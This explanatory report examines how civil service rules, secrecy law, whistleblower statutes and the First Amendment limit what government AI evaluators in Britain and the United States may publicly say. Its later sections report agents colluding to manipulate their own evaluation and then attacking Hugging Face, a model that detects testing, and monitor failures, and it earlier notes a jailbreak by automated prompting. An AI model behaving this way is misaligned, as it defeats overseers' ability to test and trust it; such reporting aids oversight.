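# Speech constraints on technical experts inside government AI evaluation bodies

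## Government AI evaluators and the ways their findings reach the public

Several governments employ scientists and engineers to test advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. They run many of these tests before a company releases its system, so they can learn of a danger weeks before anyone else outside the company. What they may say about it in public depends on their terms of employment, the checks a text must pass before publication, what political leaders want known, and the agreements under which companies provide their models.

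### The testing bodies

Britain's body is the AI Security Institute (AISI). Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced it as the AI Safety Institute at a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and it took its current name in February 2025. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would leave bias and freedom of speech to others. It has roughly 100 employees, drawn from AI companies, universities and the intelligence agencies, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

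The AI Security Institute (AISI) is now part of the Cabinet Office, the ministry that serves the prime minister. This puts it much closer to the prime minister than it was in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, where it began. The government broke up that department in July 2026, and the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) lists AISI among the functions moving to the Cabinet Office. In September, the Cabinet Office announced a new vice-chair for the institute. AISI's website is out of date and still describes the institute as part of its old department.

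Companies do not have to cooperate with AISI. Its founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), states that the institute is not a regulator, takes no responsibility for decisions to release a model, and will not certify any system as "safe".

The United States announced its own institute in the same month as Britain, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the Commerce Department. It was first called the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "The US centre" here refers to the institute under all three names. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its remit includes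 cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and tests of foreign systems for hidden backdoors. Cooperation is also voluntary. An Associated Press investigation, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that the centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. It also found that the centre's officials, formally still Commerce employees, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

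The European Union's AI Office enforces the part of the EU's AI Act that covers general-purpose models. The European Commission set it up in January 2024 inside its own directorate for communications networks and technology (European Commission, 2024). Since 2 August 2026 companies have had to cooperate with the office. It can demand documents, obtain access to models for testing, order a company to reduce a risk, and fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law-firm newsletter WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The evaluation unit had only 36 staff when these powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later.

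Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed similar institutes. Most knowledge of speech limits in this field comes from Britain and the United States.

### What an evaluation produces

A pre-deployment evaluation tests an AI model before the company releases it. The company gives the agency access under an agreement and often supplies a version with its safeguards weakened or removed, so that testers can see what the model can do as well as what it will refuse. By May 2026 the US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations under such agreements, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

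The testers then set the model tasks. One AISI task is a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. Other tests try to get past the model's safeguards. Reporters from The New York Times watched four AISI experts ask a chatbot for a recipe for anthrax. When it refused, the experts used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. The newspaper agreed not to name the chatbot, so the public did not learn one of the most useful facts, even though AISI had invited the press to watch.

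This work primarily produces measurements. For example, the AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) matched the hacking ability of the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. Another team could in principle repeat the test and get a different number.

A judgement of risk goes beyond measurements to what they mean for people outside the laboratory. AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), made one in November in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. Though "highly uncertain", they believed that AI's abilities could outpace anyone's capacity to oversee and control them, and they saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The Straits Times reported these passages in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control,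 calls for global action* (2026). No single test can produce such a judgement; it takes experience, and two competent evaluators might disagree about it.

Sometimes an evaluator also forms a view on what somebody should do, such as delay the release, fix the safeguard or pass a law. Governments restrict these recommendations more than anything else evaluators produce. Making one involves weighing the danger against jobs, investment and diplomacy, and ministers, unlike testers, answer to voters for that judgement. A more self-interested reason is that a minister who decides against a delay looks reckless once an official expert has publicly called for one. In November, Burnham called for an international agreement in his own name, using the directors' judgement as his evidence.

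These outputs are not always easy to separate. If a test shows a week before launch that a model can cause serious harm, almost anyone who hears the result will take it as a recommendation, even if the evaluators report only a number.

### The routes out

A hypothetical case makes the routes easier to compare. A company gives AISI a new model five weeks before release. With its safeguards off and no human help, the model takes over a simulated hospital network in seven out of ten attempts. The company's previous model never succeeded. Who would find out about these results?

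The obvious route is official publication, a statement in the agency's name. The agency's leadership controls it, and the ministers above them can stop it. The company usually has some say as well, since access agreements keep certain things confidential. AISI can move fast when all of them are willing. It released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced the model. But Anthropic had already told the public that Mythos existed and was dangerous, whereas nobody has announced the hospital model yet. AISI also keeps much of its research private, sharing it only with certain agencies and companies.

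In the United States, control over publishing findings has moved to higher levels of government. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped the US centre from publishing its assessments of models. Senator Ted Budd addressed his letter asking for publication to resume to the National Cyber Director and the head of the White House science office, which suggests he thought the decision lay with them (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The centre has not gone completely quiet, as NIST is still inviting comments on its draft guidance about how to run evaluations, but a hospital could not learn anything about a particular model from that guidance.

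AISI could instead advise ministers privately. Its directors decide what to write, and the minister then decides who else sees it. The November letter began as private advice. The directors wrote it on 29 November, and Burnham asked them to publish it the next day, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). A blunt private warning can therefore reach the public within a day if a prime minister wants it to. The episode shows little beyond that. Outsiders know about this letter because Burnham chose to release it, and they cannot count any that ministers kept private.

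Most findings probably go to the company first. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team (the people who attack a model to find its weaknesses), told The New York Times that the testers share what they found, and the company tries to fix it and reports back. This may well be the quickest way to make anyone safer from the hospital model. But the company then controls the information, and the fix protects people only from that one model. If open-weight models trail by four to seven months on hacking, as AISI measured, hospitals will face the same ability from another source within the year, and nobody has told them to prepare.

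The company may also mention the test in its system card, the document that describes a new model's abilities, risks and tests. The public can then learn of a government finding on the day the model launches. But the company writes the card, and unless an agreement says otherwise, it chooses whether to give a specific result, such as "seven out of ten", or a general description, such as "improved performance on cybersecurity tasks".

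Evaluators' evidence to a legislature mostly goes through ministers. Burnham (2026), in *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*, wrote to the House of Commons committee that questions prime ministers on the same day he released AISI's letter. Kyle had likewise written personally to explain AISI's new name. In Washington, Representative Ro Khanna sent his questions about the US centre's missing leadership and findings to the Commerce Secretary, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026). A committee can ask to hear from an evaluator directly, but a British civil servant giving evidence speaks for the minister.

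An evaluator could also act alone by making a personal statement, such as posting the hospital result under their own name. Nobody has to approve the post before it appears, but the employer decides what happens to the evaluator afterwards, under civil service rules in Britain and under employment law and a narrow reading of the First Amendment in the United States.

The evaluator could instead make a protected disclosure, a report of wrongdoing or danger for which an employer may not legally punish the reporter. The legislature decides by statute which dangers count and who may receive the report. The hospital case fits awkwardly because the company, though it built something alarming, handed it over for testing as promised and broke no obvious law.

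The last route is a leak, which the evaluator and a journalist control together. A leak can be faster than any other route, but it tends to come from an unnamed source and without the data. The Associated Press relied on two former officials for its account of the US centre, and they asked for anonymity "to avoid repercussions for current staffers". Powerful people also brief the press anonymously. The news that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House reached the press through a White House official, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

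If the same finding were made in the EU, the AI Office could order the company to reduce the risk without first having to persuade anyone. Independent scientists on an official panel can also send the office a formal alert. The Commission decides whether to tell the public, though some information gets out indirectly. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) notes that in November the office briefed its advisory forum, which includes civil society groups and companies, on AI capabilities and incidents.

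### Whose silence it is

A government evaluator may say nothing about a danger for at least three reasons, and outsiders cannot tell which from the silence alone. People who argue about "gagged scientists" often confuse these reasons.

Limits on what an agency may publish are separate from limits on what its employees may say. If the White House stops the US centre from publishing its assessments, the agency can't issue them in its own name, even if its employees are free to talk about other things. AISI publishes a lot, but its staff are civil servants who may not campaign in public for a law. A country can have either limit without the other, and lifting one does little for someone restricted by the other.

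Self-censorship means staying silent for fear of consequences when no rule or order requires it. It is the hardest of the three to establish because a person who decides not to raise a subject leaves no document behind, whereas a halt in publication shows up as missing reports and limits on staff are mostly set out in public documents. The request for anonymity by two former staff of the US centre is suggestive, since they thought that speaking openly could hurt colleagues still there. It shows that they expected retaliation, but not that any took place or that anyone still at the centre has held back a finding.

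These limits may make warnings rarer, later, weaker or less believed. In the hospital case, the result might never get beyond AISI, ministers and the company, or it might reach hospitals only after the model is on sale, or only as a vague phrase in a system card. The limits could lower or raise the credibility of what experts say. People may discount a reassuring statement if they know that ministers approved every word, but they may equally discount an alarming one from an expert who has spent the year campaigning for regulation.

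In Britain and the United States, the company handed over the model voluntarily, and it might not have done so without a promise of discretion. The alternative to a muted warning could therefore have been no test at all, and nobody in government would have known about the hospital network. This is the strongest argument for restraint, but it is much weaker in the EU, where a company that withholds its model now risks a fine.

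## What British civil service rules allow an evaluator to say

Most people who join the AI Security Institute (AISI) from a company or a university become civil servants, under the same conduct rules as tax inspectors. AISI's recent job advert, *Expression of Interest*, offers researchers "opportunities to publish and collaborate externally" and also refers them to the Civil Service Code. The code was not written specifically for AI evaluators, and its effect on them depends largely on how managers and ministers interpret it.

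### The Civil Service Code

Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, the Code must require civil servants to work with integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality. (Special advisers, the political appointees who work for ministers, can be exempt from the last two.) The prime minister issues the Code and can change its details without a new Act, but can't drop the four values. The Code forms part of each civil servant's contract, according to the Civil Service Commission's *The Civil Service Code*. Breaking it can therefore lead to discipline or dismissal, but isn't in itself a crime.

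Two of the values encourage an evaluator to be blunt. Civil servants must set out the facts truthfully and base their advice to ministers on the evidence, so an AISI director who softened an alarming result to please a minister would be in breach. But the Civil Service Code (Civil Service, 2015) also forbids them to "disclose official information without authority". This ban covers all official information, not only secrets, so it applies even to an unpublished test score that would embarrass nobody.

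The Institute for Government, a think tank, defines impartiality as judging a case on its merits and serving governments of different parties equally well. Impartiality doesn't require neutrality about facts. A finding that a model can take over a hospital network favours no party, though it could come to favour one if the parties disagree about AI regulation and one of them cites it.

There is a decent argument for this rule. An evaluator who campaigns against a policy this year may have to brief a minister who supports it next year, and that minister will wonder whether the briefing is slanted. Ministers who expect to read their officials' objections in the newspaper may also stop asking for them, so speaking publicly could leave evaluators with fewer chances to advise the people in power.

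### Publications and the press

The Code sets out principles, and the longer Civil Service Management Code sets out the procedure. Civil servants must clear in advance any material for publication or public discussion that "draws on official information or experience", as the Cabinet Office minister Georgia Gould told Parliament in July 2025. For evaluators, the important word is "experience". A security researcher may have spent ten years elsewhere before joining AISI, but much of what they know about unreleased models will come from the job, and they will find it hard to write anything interesting about those models without drawing on it.

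Contact with journalists is more tightly controlled. In March 2015 the government added a line to the Code requiring ministerial authorisation for "any contact with the media". *Civil Servants* (Gould, 2025) confirmed that the requirement still stood. Ministers needn't approve every call, though. The accompanying wording let them give standing permission for "blocks of posts or areas of activities", as quoted in *Change to Whitehall media rules prompts attack on Francis Maude by unions* (Aston, 2015). If AISI's researchers have such permission, it doesn't appear to be public.

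The Cabinet Office said in 2015 that it was only clarifying existing rules, but unions disagreed. Dave Penman, who led the FDA union, told Press Gazette that the rule was unworkable and gave the example of a prosecutor whom reporters approach outside a court. The Science Media Centre, a press office that puts journalists in touch with scientists, objected on behalf of researchers in government. Delay is a large part of the problem for these researchers, because a reporter with a deadline that afternoon will ring somebody else.

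In practice many officials ignored the rule. Public Sector Executive said in *Downing Street defends Civil Service gag order* that it often spoke to civil servants who had no ministerial authorisation. This is limited comfort, because when managers enforce a broad rule only occasionally, employees have to guess which conversation will get them into trouble.

After a later dispute over officials speaking at public events, the head of the civil service, Sir Chris Wormald, confirmed that "scientific and medical experts can continue public and media engagements", according to Civil Service World's *Think tank welcomes 'relaxation' of rules on civil servants speaking in public*. AI evaluators would presumably count as scientific experts, but they would still have to clear what they say in interviews.

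AISI's staff do speak to the press under their own names. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, told The New York Times in May that the speed of the technology compared with governments kept her up at night. The remark is fairly pointed for an official, but it criticises governments in general rather than a particular policy or minister.

### Elections

The rules tighten for about six weeks before a general election, when civil servants avoid announcements and publicity that could influence the campaign or appear intended to. In 2024 this period ran from 25 May to 4 July. The Cabinet Office issues new guidance each time, and lighter restrictions apply before local elections.

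If AISI had found the hospital result in the second week of a general election campaign, an urgent warning about public safety could still have gone out, because essential government business continues and ministers stay in office. A routine report on trends in AI capabilities would probably have had to wait. A serious finding about an unreleased model falls between these cases and is harder to decide, especially if one party is campaigning on a promise to regulate AI. Officials would have a respectable reason to hold the finding back for a month. But hacking ability spreads to open-weight models within four to seven months, so the delay would use up a substantial part of the warning time.

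### Official secrets

Breaking the rules above can cost an evaluator a job. Breaking the Official Secrets Act 1989 can mean up to two years in prison.

The Act protects information about subjects including security and intelligence, defence, international relations and crime. For most civil servants outside the intelligence agencies, it generally applies only when a disclosure is damaging in one of the ways it defines. Much of AISI's work falls outside the Act, but some is probably covered because AISI tests for chemical, biological and cyber threats and works with the security agencies. The provisions on crime also cover information whose release would be likely to result in an offence, which might well include a reliable method for getting a chatbot to give instructions for producing anthrax.

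The Act has no public-interest defence, so a defendant can't win by proving that the public needed to know. This goes back to Clive Ponting, a Ministry of Defence official who sent an MP documents about the sinking of an Argentine warship. Ponting argued that the disclosure was in the interests of the state, and a jury acquitted him in 1985. When Parliament replaced the relevant law four years later, it ruled out that argument. The House of Lords, then the highest court, confirmed this in 2002 in the case of David Shayler, a former MI5 officer, partly because he could have asked for permission to disclose or taken his concerns to designated officials. In 2020 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended adding a public-interest defence, but the government did not add one when it rewrote other secrecy laws in 2023.

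The argument for leaving it out is that someone who has read one file can't know what else its release would expose. An evaluator might publish a weakness in a model to warn its users, unaware that an intelligence agency is watching a hostile group exploit it. The problem with the judges' reasoning is that the people who can grant permission may be the ones the disclosure would embarrass.

The Act also applies when staff can speak without clearance. The Ministry of Defence's *Contact with the media and communicating in public* lets defence staff make some public communications without authorisation, but they remain responsible for complying with the Act when they do.

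### Secondees, contractors and former staff

Not everyone at AISI is a civil servant. The AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* mentions in its notes on benefits that the institute also takes people on secondment from other employers and uses consulting contracts. These people usually accept the same standards in their secondment agreement or contract, but enforcement differs. For example, the 2009 *Code of Conduct* of Defra, the environment ministry, expected temporary workers and suppliers to follow the civil service values but exempted them from its discipline policy. The obvious sanction for a consultant is to end the contract, which may be quicker than disciplining an employee.

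The Official Secrets Act applies without any such agreement. It explicitly covers government contractors, and a secondee who provides services to a minister's department would almost certainly count as a contractor, if not as a Crown servant.

| Rule | Employee | Secondee or contractor | After leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Service Code | Applies through the employment contract | Usually applies through the agreement or contract | The ban on disclosing official information continues |
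| Clearance of publications and press contact | Applies | Usually applies in the same way | Mostly ends, with exceptions such as memoirs |
| Pre-election restrictions | Apply | Usually apply in the same way | End |
| Official Secrets Act 1989 | Applies | Applies | Continues for life |

Former evaluators are therefore much freer to give opinions than to disclose facts. They can campaign for any AI law but still can't reveal an unpublished result that explains why they want it, so the public has to judge the opinion without that evidence. The rules on jobs after government can also temporarily stop some leavers from lobbying their old colleagues, though these rules restrict private influence more than public speech.

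### Evidence to Parliament

Under Cabinet Office guidance called the Osmotherly Rules, civil servants, including evaluators, give evidence to select committees, the groups of MPs who examine government policy, on behalf of ministers and under their direction. A committee may ask for a particular official, and ministers normally agree, but the minister has the final say on who attends. Witnesses should keep to facts and explanations of government policy, and avoid debating the merits of politically contentious alternatives. The House of Commons has never formally accepted these rules, but it mostly tolerates them in practice.

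Officials acting under direction still may not be evasive. The *Ministerial Code* (2022), since replaced, told ministers to require officials to give committees "accurate, truthful and full information". If MPs asked an AISI researcher for the hospital model's success rate, the researcher couldn't understate it, but could decline to give it on grounds of confidentiality or security and leave the minister to defend the refusal. If MPs asked whether Parliament should ban the model, the researcher would have to say that this was a question for ministers.

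MPs often question ministers directly. On 4 September 2026, a House of Commons committee wrote to ask the government how confident it was that AI developers test their models robustly before release. AISI's staff are probably better placed to answer than any minister.

The Business and Trade Committee had trouble getting a meeting with the evaluators themselves. *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (Business and Trade Committee, 2026) records that three ministers appeared on the final panel of the committee's inquiry into AI and work on 8 July. The committee also asked in July to meet AISI. On 7 September its chair, Byrne (2026), wrote to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, to complain that the request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. AISI had finally proposed a date, but it fell in the party conference recess,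 when the MPs would be away. Byrne wrote that the meeting was "central" to the evidence the committee needed to finish its inquiry, and that public institutions should not treat Parliament this way. He asked for an answer by 15 September and copied in the minister for AI.

Neither side appears to have published a reply, and it is unclear whether the meeting took place. On 18 November the committee, by then called the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, published a report on AI safety, *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The report calls AISI's work "invaluable", so the episode doesn't seem to have lowered the committee's opinion of the institute.

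It would be a stretch to call this a gag, since AISI is small, it was moving between departments that July, and overloaded offices do lose track of invitations. But another technical body, the National Cyber Security Centre, answered MPs faster that summer, and it is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The Treasury Committee's *Correspondence from the Chair to the National Cyber Security Centre* (2026) contains a letter about frontier AI dated 25 June, and its *Correspondence from the National Cyber Security Centre to the Chair* (2026) shows that the centre replied on 16 July. The comparison is rough because a letter is easier to produce than a meeting, but secrecy alone can't explain AISI's two-month delay if part of an intelligence agency can answer MPs in three weeks.

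### Three draft posts

On Friday 27 November 2026, a hypothetical AISI researcher drafts three posts for a personal social media account whose profile names AISI as their employer.

The result post repeats AISI's published estimate of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking. Publication was authorised, so repeating the estimate discloses nothing. Read literally, the Management Code might still require clearance because the post draws on official information, though a manager seems very unlikely to object. The risk is in the replies, because an honest answer about which model did worst, or whether the team was surprised, could disclose something new. If a journalist is asking, the conversation also becomes contact with the media.

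The control post reads, "No known method can ensure that we stay in control of systems like these." The best argument for allowing it is that many researchers outside government would say the same, and the evaluator may have believed it before joining AISI. But the post clearly draws on official experience, and readers will take it as a hint of what AISI thinks privately, even if the evaluator's profile says "views my own". It is safest to assume the post needs clearance, and a cautious manager could refuse on the ground that it implies criticism of the government's reliance on voluntary cooperation.

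The answer would be different by the following Monday evening. That afternoon, Downing Street published a letter in which AISI's directors said almost the same thing. Although the claim had been just as true on Friday, a researcher could now link to the letter and quote it.

The pause post calls on companies to stop training more powerful models until someone finds such a method. The government hadn't adopted this recommendation, which would also conflict with the position of the AI Security Institute (AISI). In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out which safety practices AISI considered most urgent, but stressed that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". AISI can evidently make recommendations in its own name. When an employee makes a stronger one alone, readers give it the agency's authority even though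 the agency hasn't approved it.

The pause post could also do practical damage, because AISI depends on the goodwill of the companies that would have to pause. Anthropic had reportedly withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. This post is the most likely of the three drafts to lead to discipline.

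Even here, the rules are vague in some cases. They bar senior civil servants and the grades just below them from national political activity, which includes speaking publicly on matters of national political controversy. Most other office staff need permission for it. It is unclear when a pause in AI training would become such a controversy. It might be when a party leader demands one, or when it is in the newspapers every week. It is also unclear what would happen if the researcher signed an open letter without naming AISI, or wrote "a pause would give safety research time to catch up". That sentence states a likely effect without recommending a pause, but most readers would take it as support for one.

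Faced with this, many researchers would probably delete the pause post, and quite a few would also delete the control post, even if no rule forbade it. Asking for permission takes little effort, but it draws attention to the researcher, and a manager's easiest answer is "no". In 2009 a home secretary dismissed the government drugs adviser David Nutt, who wasn't even a civil servant, after he publicly disagreed with policy.

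### Raising a concern inside government

Under the Code, an evaluator who is asked to act against its values, or who sees a colleague doing so, should first raise the concern with a line manager or one of the department's nominated officers, who advise staff on these concerns. If the response isn't reasonable, the evaluator can take the complaint to the Civil Service Commission, which is independent of the department. The department must not punish anyone for raising the concern.

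The researcher would have a strong complaint under this route if a manager told them to leave the hospital result out of a briefing so that a minister wouldn't see it, because that would conflict with honesty and objectivity. The route doesn't help if the minister reads the full briefing and decides to do nothing. Ministers may weigh a risk differently from their experts, and the Code requires officials to accept the decision. An official who still can't carry out an instruction after using these procedures has to resign.

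The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 goes further and can protect disclosures made outside government. It covers most workers, including many contractors and agency staff. A worker must reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and that it tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger. These include crime, breach of a legal obligation, and likely danger to anyone's health or safety. The hospital model could fall under health or safety even if the company has broken no law, because a tool that can shut down a hospital plausibly endangers patients.

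The Act's protection also depends on whom the evaluator tells. Telling the employer has the fewest conditions. The Act also protects disclosures to certain outside bodies on an official list, mostly regulators, each for its own subject, but Britain has no regulator for frontier AI to put on that list. The evaluator can also go to a newspaper, but this is much riskier. They must believe the information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and usually must have tried the employer first or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. Going public must also be reasonable overall, and a tribunal deciding this considers whether the disclosure broke a duty of confidentiality that the employer owed to someone else. AISI owes such duties to the companies whose models it tests, so the promises it made to get access to the hospital model would count against the evaluator.

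This protection does not apply if the disclosure is a crime under the Official Secrets Act. Where it does apply, it mostly provides a remedy afterwards. An employment tribunal can compensate someone who has lost a job, but nobody can tell an evaluator in advance whether they will win. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed insufficient protection for whistleblowers among ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety.

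### The letter of 29 November

AISI's public statements can still be frank under these rules. The best evidence is the letter that Henry de Zoete and his director of research, Nate Burnikell, sent to the prime minister on 29 November 2026.

The directors told Burnham that there were "no known methods" that could guarantee a model will always do what its developers want (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). The Straits Times quoted their statement that current safety methods had "significant limitations". They also warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might come only "once it is already under way" (Self, 2026, *Burnham*). This warning is awkward for a government that would like to wait for proof before acting.

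They backed the judgement with figures from the companies and from AISI's tests. By Anthropic's count, which Faisal also gives, AI was leading 26 percent of the company's research and development by August, up from below 1 percent in February. AISI had earlier found that the length of hacking task a model could complete alone was doubling every eight months. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the doubling time had fallen below five months by February 2026, and that the strongest models since then had improved faster still.

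The letter also gave specific results for a named product, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In AISI's tests, the model suspected in 85 percent of runs that it was being tested, which makes its good behaviour harder to trust. AISI also had it check transcripts of another model's work for known safety violations. It missed 19 percent of the violations, and 51 percent when it could also read the other model's written reasoning.

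Other passages concerned how little the companies can see. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a detailed German blog post on the letter, reports that about 30,000 AI agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform. Automatic monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts, and people read roughly 50 of those. The post also says that in July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another coordinated for five days to manipulate their own evaluation. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI found out when Hugging Face reported the break-in.

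So the rules don't prevent blunt warnings, even ones that embarrass a company on which AISI depends. They arguably require such warnings in private advice, where the duties of honesty and objectivity apply fully. The directors were also careful in the way the Code encourages. They stressed their uncertainty, and in the passages that Burnham and the press quoted, they described a danger and left the remedy to ministers.

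The next day, Burnham told the Liaison Committee that the letter "came in yesterday", read out two passages and promised to publish the rest that afternoon. Byrne (2026) posted the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Burnham then set out four principles for an international agreement: human control, transparency, independent checks and AI for good. At 15:14, the Prime Minister's Office announced the same policy and a new Cabinet committee on AI that Burnham would chair. It posted the letter ten minutes later. The AI Security Institute (AISI) also published the letter on its own website, with its *Technical primer* on how companies use AI to build AI.

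This looks planned. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday, the day before the date on the letter. He told the committee that he had taken "considerable advice" before speaking, and that he had promised in September to put AI at the top of Britain's agenda for its presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. He may well have formed much of the policy before the letter arrived, and the directors may have written it expecting publication. This doesn't make their findings less true, and AISI's earlier advice may have helped to persuade him. But the letter supported an announcement he was about to make, so it is a poor test of what happens to a warning that a prime minister doesn't want.

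That summer, the MPs on Byrne's committee waited almost two months for AISI to offer them a date. But when the prime minister wanted the institute's views in public, they were online in a day, and Byrne heard the main conclusions from Burnham in committee. Under the Osmotherly Rules, this is roughly how the system should work, with evaluators informing ministers and ministers informing Parliament.

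If Burnham had read the same four pages and done nothing, de Zoete and Burnikell would have had few options. A minister who ignores good advice doesn't breach the Code, so they would have had nothing to take to the Civil Service Commission. They could have tried to rely on the whistleblowing law, though that might not have succeeded. Or they could have resigned and told the public they were worried, without revealing the unpublished test results that were the reason.

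## What American law allows a federal evaluator to say

The First Amendment restricts the US government even when it acts as an employer. It gives a tester at the US centre fairly good protection for an opinion about AI posted at the weekend, and almost none for a test result reported at work. Federal whistleblower laws protect some of the speech that the Constitution doesn't, but they make exceptions for classified information and company secrets, and the centre handles both.

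### The constitutional test

When a public employee claims that an employer punished them for speaking, a court first asks whether speaking was part of the job, a test set by the Supreme Court in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006). Richard Ceballos, a Los Angeles prosecutor, concluded that a police affidavit contained serious misstatements and wrote a memo recommending that his office drop the case. His superiors went ahead with the prosecution, and he said they later transferred him and denied him a promotion. The Court ruled against him 5–4, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on the case. It held that employees who speak "pursuant to their official duties" do not speak as citizens, so the First Amendment does not shield them from discipline. An agency can't widen this rule just by writing a broad job description. OnLabor notes that Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion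 did not rely on the formal description and advised later courts not to.

If the speech fell outside the employee's job duties, the court asks whether it dealt with a matter of public concern. In *Connick v. Myers* (1983), a New Orleans prosecutor unhappy about a transfer gave her colleagues a questionnaire on office morale and management. The Supreme Court treated most of it as a workplace grievance, and she lost. A warning about a model that can attack hospitals would easily pass this step.

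The court then weighs the speech against the employer's interest in running its office. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), an Illinois school board had dismissed a teacher for a letter to a newspaper about how the board raised and spent money. The teacher won, partly because the letter had not disrupted his teaching or his daily working relationships. This step might be harder for an evaluator, because the US centre depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. The government could argue that a tester's public attack on a company makes future tests less likely. A court would want some evidence of this, and a tester who criticised the industry in general would have a stronger case. Agencies have nevertheless disciplined federal scientists for open dissent.

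The government has a heavier burden when it restricts the speech of a large group of employees in advance. *United States v. National Treasury Employees Union* (1995) concerned a law that stopped federal staff from accepting payment for speeches and articles, even on subjects unrelated to their work, such as a government microbiologist's dance reviews. The Court refused to enforce the ban against most staff because it deterred a great deal of harmless speech and the government had little evidence of harm. The case would help evaluators fight a ban on all public comment about AI, but would help less against a narrow rule on unpublished test results.

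The Supreme Court addressed testimony separately in *Lane v. Franks* (2014). Edward Lane, who ran a youth programme at an Alabama community college, dismissed a state legislator who was on the payroll but did no work. He testified about it under subpoena, and the college later dismissed him. The Court held unanimously that the First Amendment protected his testimony, even though he had learned the facts at work, because testifying was not ordinarily part of his duties. A tester who answers a congressional subpoena could rely on this ruling, but the Court did not decide whether the same protection covers employees who testify as part of their job.

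### Why a test result has the least protection

Suppose the company with the hospital model takes it to the US centre instead of AISI, and a tester there gets the same result: seven of ten attacks succeed. Because producing that number and reporting it to a manager is part of the tester's job, *Garcetti* leaves the tester with no First Amendment claim if the manager dislikes the number and moves the tester to duller work.

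*Garcetti* would probably not bar the tester's claim, because giving the number to a reporter is not part of the job. But the government would then have its strongest argument in the balancing step, because the company shared its model in confidence and the tester knows the number only because both sides trusted the centre with it.

American law protects a federal evaluator's opinions much better than disclosures of information from the job. Of the three posts that the British researcher drafted, the call for a pause in AI training was the most likely to lead to discipline. In the United States it might be the safest of the three, because it concerns a public question and discloses nothing from the job, but a hospital would learn nothing about the attack from it.

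Justice John Paul Stevens, who dissented in *Garcetti*, called it "perverse" to give employees a reason to go public before they talk frankly to their superiors. The majority replied that an employer must be able to control the work it pays for, and that judges should not oversee every memo. This is a reasonable point for an evaluation body, which must be able to discipline a tester who repeatedly reports wrong results, but the same power also covers testers whose results are correct.

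The Court left open whether its rule applies to teaching and scholarship at public universities, and FIRE, a free-speech group, has asked it to settle the question. A government tester who writes research papers could try to claim any such exception, but the claim would be weak because the justices were discussing professors.

### Whistleblower law

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 forbids agencies from punishing most federal employees for disclosing information they reasonably believe shows lawbreaking, serious mismanagement or waste, misuse of official power, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Unlike the First Amendment, the Act can protect what employees tell their own supervisors. Congress strengthened the Act in 2012 and clarified that it can cover disclosures employees make as part of their normal duties.

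A federal evaluator would rely mainly on the Whistleblower Protection Act's protection for disclosing a danger to the public. Courts consider how likely the harm is, how soon it would come and how serious it would be. Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, told The Washington Post in 2003 that a shortage of officers was making parks and roads less safe. Her agency dismissed her. The Act did protect her, but it took seven years for her to win her job back, in 2011.

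The hospital result points to a serious harm, but its likelihood is harder to establish because the company may fix the model before releasing it. The danger also comes from a private company, and the Merit Systems Protection Board, the tribunal for federal staff, has generally protected reports of private wrongdoing only when they also implicate the government's interests or reputation. The tester may therefore be safer reporting that officials buried the result than reporting the result alone.

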